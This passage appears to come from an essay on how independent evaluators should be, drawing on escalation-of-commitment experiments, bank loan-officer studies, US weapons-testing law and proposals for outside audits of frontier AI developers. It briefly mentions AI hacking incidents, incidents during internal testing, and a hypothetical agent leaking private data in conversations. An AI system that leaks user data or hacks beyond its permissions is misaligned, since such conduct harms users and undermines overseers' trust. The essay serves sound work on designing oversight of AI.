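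*Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment* (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2022) revisited the question in two experiments. FORRT classifies the results as mixed and quotes the finding that the first experiment gave no evidence of "temporal stability". If the benefit of a handover does fade, this may be because a successor who puts in more money soon has their own decision to defend.

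### How successors inherit beliefs

A successor may share the predecessor's optimism from the first day. In *Preference-based escalation*, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey found that people who inherited a plan they preferred reinvested as much as those who had chosen it. The 2023 reinvestment experiments suggest, however, that preference is only part of the explanation.

Preference may matter more in companies than in laboratories. Experimenters assign inheritors at random, so some inheritors dislike the plan. But a board that still believes in a project will tend to appoint someone who believes in it too, often the predecessor's deputy. Most of the optimism then remains after a new person takes over the decision.

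Sympathy for the predecessor can have a similar effect. *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) reports three experiments. In the first, 55 students read about a man who had put $5 million into a division that then did badly. Students who had imagined his thoughts and feelings gave that division more of a new $10 million than students who had tried to stay objective. In the second, 54 students took over from a manager who had hired a poor employee. Those who had first described a day in the manager's life from his point of view gave the employee better pay and more holiday.

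The third experiment involved 33 economics students, who presumably knew to ignore sunk costs. They learned nothing personal about their predecessor, but those who first wrote about a time they had worked with others invested more in the predecessor's failing choice than those who wrote about working alone.

The effects ranged from 0.58 to 0.96 standard deviations, but the groups were small and the first two results were only just significant (p = 0.04 for both). Gunia and colleagues also had no group that had made the first choice itself, so we can't tell how much of a handover's benefit is lost when the successor sympathizes with the predecessor. Still, the usual handover meeting, where the predecessor explains the reasons for each decision, is close to asking the successor to take the predecessor's perspective. It would be safer to hold the meeting after the successor has recorded a first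 opinion.

### Evidence from bank lending

Bank loans provide better evidence than imagined investments because borrowers eventually repay or default. In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. Turnover among senior executives predicted that a bank would set aside more money for loan losses and write off more bad loans. The losses did not predict turnover, which counts against the idea that executives had lost their jobs because of bad loans.

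This fits the theory that the old executives were too attached to their loans. But new executives also benefit from writing off old loans quickly, because their predecessors get the blame and later results look better. Accountants call this taking a "big bath". A rise in write-offs therefore doesn't by itself show that the newcomers valued the loans more accurately.

*The Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending During A Crisis* (Tantri, 2024) tests this using India's state-controlled banks, which make their chief executives retire at 60. Age rather than performance therefore determined which banks got a new chief executive during the 2008 financial crisis, and 11 of the 27 did. The central bank had also begun to let banks restructure troubled loans, for example by giving borrowers more time, without recording a loss, so banks could easily postpone bad news.

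Banks with a new chief executive were 28.9% less likely to lend to firms whose earnings had not covered their interest payments even before the crisis, and 29.6% less likely to restructure those firms' loans. Years later, the central bank sent auditors to re-examine the loans. The auditors' loss estimates exceeded the banks' own by a wider margin at banks that had kept their old chief executive, so the new chief executives had been right to be stricter.

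Tantri attributes this to career incentives. A chief executive close to retirement can leave the losses for a successor to report, and good accounts help in finding another job. In normal times, old and new chief executives treated weak borrowers alike. In a crisis, a new chief executive whose bank was short of capital also postponed losses, since admitting them could have made the bank fail. Attachment to one's own loans would not easily explain that. The handover seems to have worked by removing a reason to hide losses, so it failed when the new chief executive had a similar reason.

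### Reports that improve before the successor arrives

*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studies a multinational bank in Argentina whose loan officers rated their borrowers' risk every month from 1 (safest) to 5 (riskiest). The bank's policy was to move each borrower to a different officer after about three years.

During the first two years, the ratings became more optimistic and less useful. By the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, after allowing for other banks' ratings of the same firms. By the end of the third year, when a successor was likely to take over soon, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default. A computer's ratings of the same firms showed no such pattern.

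The improvement also appeared when the borrower ended up staying with the same officer, so expecting a successor was enough to produce it. Around an actual handover, the departing and incoming officers' ratings predicted defaults equally well, so the new officer added no measurable accuracy at that point. Either the old officers had already known about the bad borrowers, or they looked harder once they expected someone to check.

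Loan officers had good reason to report problems themselves. An officer who downgraded a borrower in the third year lost about 15% of the firms in their portfolio, but the damage was two to four times as large if a successor exposed the problem. An AI company might get a similar benefit by telling its own reviewers that another team will later examine a random sample of what they approved.

Closer checking can backfire, though. *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that both extra monitoring and new decision-makers reduced escalation in commercial lending. But some lenders avoided downgrading risky borrowers to keep the organisation from intervening, and became more committed to those borrowers. If a poor safety rating brings a team weeks of extra review, the people who assign the rating have the same temptation to avoid giving a poor one.

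Requiring a second person's approval can also change what the first person writes. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) examined 10,568 ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. Loan officers, whose pay or promotion depended partly on how much they lent, proposed higher ratings when a credit officer had to approve them. The credit officers expected this and lowered many of the ratings. More experienced loan officers inflated the parts that were hardest to check.

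The approval step did not make the ratings more informative overall. This may partly reflect differences between the banks, because some required approval for nearly every rating and others for almost none. But a safety team that routinely discounts the builders' claims should expect the builders to start exaggerating them.

### Independence written into rules

American law limits the role of a weapon's builders in its operational test, a trial under realistic conditions before full production. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* bars the contractor's employees from taking part in this test for a major system, except in jobs they will also do when the military uses it in combat. It also bars a contractor that helped develop the system from helping to set the criteria for evaluating it.

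The Pentagon's director of operational testing must approve the test plan in writing. The director generally cannot hire advisers who worked on the system, and an inspector general reviews every exception. Congress receives the same report from the director as the defence secretary, and full production has to wait for it. These last two rules protect a finding after the evaluator has made it, which matters as much as the evaluator's distance from the system. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with GPT-4o, but the company could overrule them without anyone outside knowing.

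The evaluator's independence is incomplete because the weapon programme's own budget pays for the tests. A law of December 2025, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, also creates an alternative route that lets new software programmes, and others the defence secretary selects, skip the initial operational test. On this route, the director gets unrestricted access to all the raw test data but can no longer insist on approving the tests first. Some of the data may come from the contractor, with independent validation "if needed", so an independent evaluator may be relying on evidence that isn't independent.

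Banks use statistical models to estimate things like the risk of default. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on checking these models. It recommended that the people who validate a model generally be people who didn't develop it, don't use it, and have no stake in whether it is found valid. It let developers do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed that work critically. This compromise makes use of the developers' knowledge, but the reviewer has to look for tests that the developers never thought to run.

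DO-178C, the main international standard for aircraft software, requires much less distance. A check counts as independent if someone other than the item's developer does it, so a colleague on the same team qualifies. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more checks must be independent. A colleague is a sensible choice for a narrow task, such as confirming that each requirement has a test, because the main risk there is developers checking their own work. But the colleague may still misread the requirement in the same way as the developer.

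### When distant evaluators lack staff and knowledge

An evaluator's legal independence is of little use without enough staff. In May 2025, the defence secretary ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members (Defense One, *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025). A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). It also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

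*Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand that oversight. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes the auditors' concern that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

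No one has shown that the cuts let a particular fault through. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, since the armed services still run their own tests. That would leave more of the work to evaluators in the second and third rows of the table. The Pentagon has also stopped publishing its testing reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026), so outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the former officials were right.

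Some knowledge is hard to pass on even when everybody cooperates. The Swiss bank study cites earlier research in which banks collected and used less "soft" information, such as an impression of an owner's competence, when the person approving a loan was further from the person who knew the borrower. An engineer's suspicion that one part of a program is fragile is also soft information. It may be correct but seem to have too little evidence behind it to include in a report for strangers.

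Newcomers may also be too strict. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (2018) notes that incoming chief executives know less about their banks' risks, because bank operations are opaque and can change quickly. Schulz-Hardt warns, in a project description for Germany's main research funding agency, the DFG, that remedies for escalation of commitment can end projects that would have recovered. An evaluator who can't tell a temporary setback from a hopeless design will raise more false alarms. The experiments on failing investments rarely count these.

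Involving evaluators earlier can limit the loss. In December 2025, GAO recommended that weapons testers have a say in the strategy for acquiring a system, well before there is anything to test. This gives them time to learn where the difficulties are, but it also makes them partly responsible for the plan.

### Outside evaluation of AI developers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test their most advanced models for serious risks. A company can skip this if its model is about as safe as one that has already passed such an assessment, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce. But the company finds and appoints its own evaluators, so they still have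 a reason to please it.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes internal reviews that a model needs before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use. Early reviews are valuable because several of the 2026 incidents happened during testing or internal use, so an outside review just before release would have come too late. However, employees with a stake in the company's success still decide whether a model moves forward, and if the builders write the safety case, the reviewers rely on material the builders prepared.

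Proposals for outside audits vary widely in how much they would require. The Paris Call, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, includes a promise of outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web. A developer could sign it and change very little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine companies' practices as well as their models, with secure access to confidential information. It defines four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

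Under any of these arrangements, outsiders need access, time and some idea of where the system is weak. Suppose an agent leaks private data in one of every 1,000 conversations. Outsiders who have time to review 300 random conversations have about a 26% chance of seeing a leak, and they would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. A builder might know that leaks are most likely when a customer changes their email address. If one in 50 of those conversations produces a leak, outsiders who know where to look need only about 150 of them for a 95% chance.

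If outside evaluators asked the builders where to look, they would concentrate on the weaknesses the builders already know about. They would do better to spend part of their time testing before any briefing and the rest afterwards.

Developers can often refuse to help evaluators. Anthropic withheld one model from the UK AI Security Institute, and negotiated the terms on which METR could investigate its hacking incidents. The Pentagon's testing director has a legal right to the test data and doesn't have to bargain for it. An AI evaluator without such a right may go easy on a developer to keep its access to the next model, even if it takes no money from the developer. Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access, since a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or a description of its security flaws would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Auditors could examine such material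 on the developer's premises.

### A proposed rule

One way to choose an evaluator is to identify the most likely cause of error and appoint the evaluator closest to the builder who is free of it. Nobody has tested this rule. It favours closeness because evaluators further from the builder usually know less about the system.

- If familiarity is the main concern, as with slips or untested cases, use a colleague who has not read the work, or a model in a new conversation.
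- If the team is attached to its plan, use another unit, and ask candidates what they think of the plan before appointing one.
- If the builders may share a false belief, choose a reviewer with different training or a different method of checking, wherever that reviewer sits.
- If the organisation gains from a favourable verdict, use an outside body that the builder neither selects nor pays, and settle its access before the work begins.

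Often more than one cause applies. The company with the refund agent, for example, may have promised investors a launch date and also have engineers who are fond of their design. An outside evaluator avoids both problems but would benefit from the embedded reviewer's list of weak points, which it should open only after its first round of tests. If the company can't tell which cause matters most, it can plant faults in a copy of the agent and have a colleague, another unit and an outside team each test it. If the outside team finds no more faults than the colleague does, the company can use the colleague for routine checks and save the outside team for decisions in which the company's own interests are at stake.
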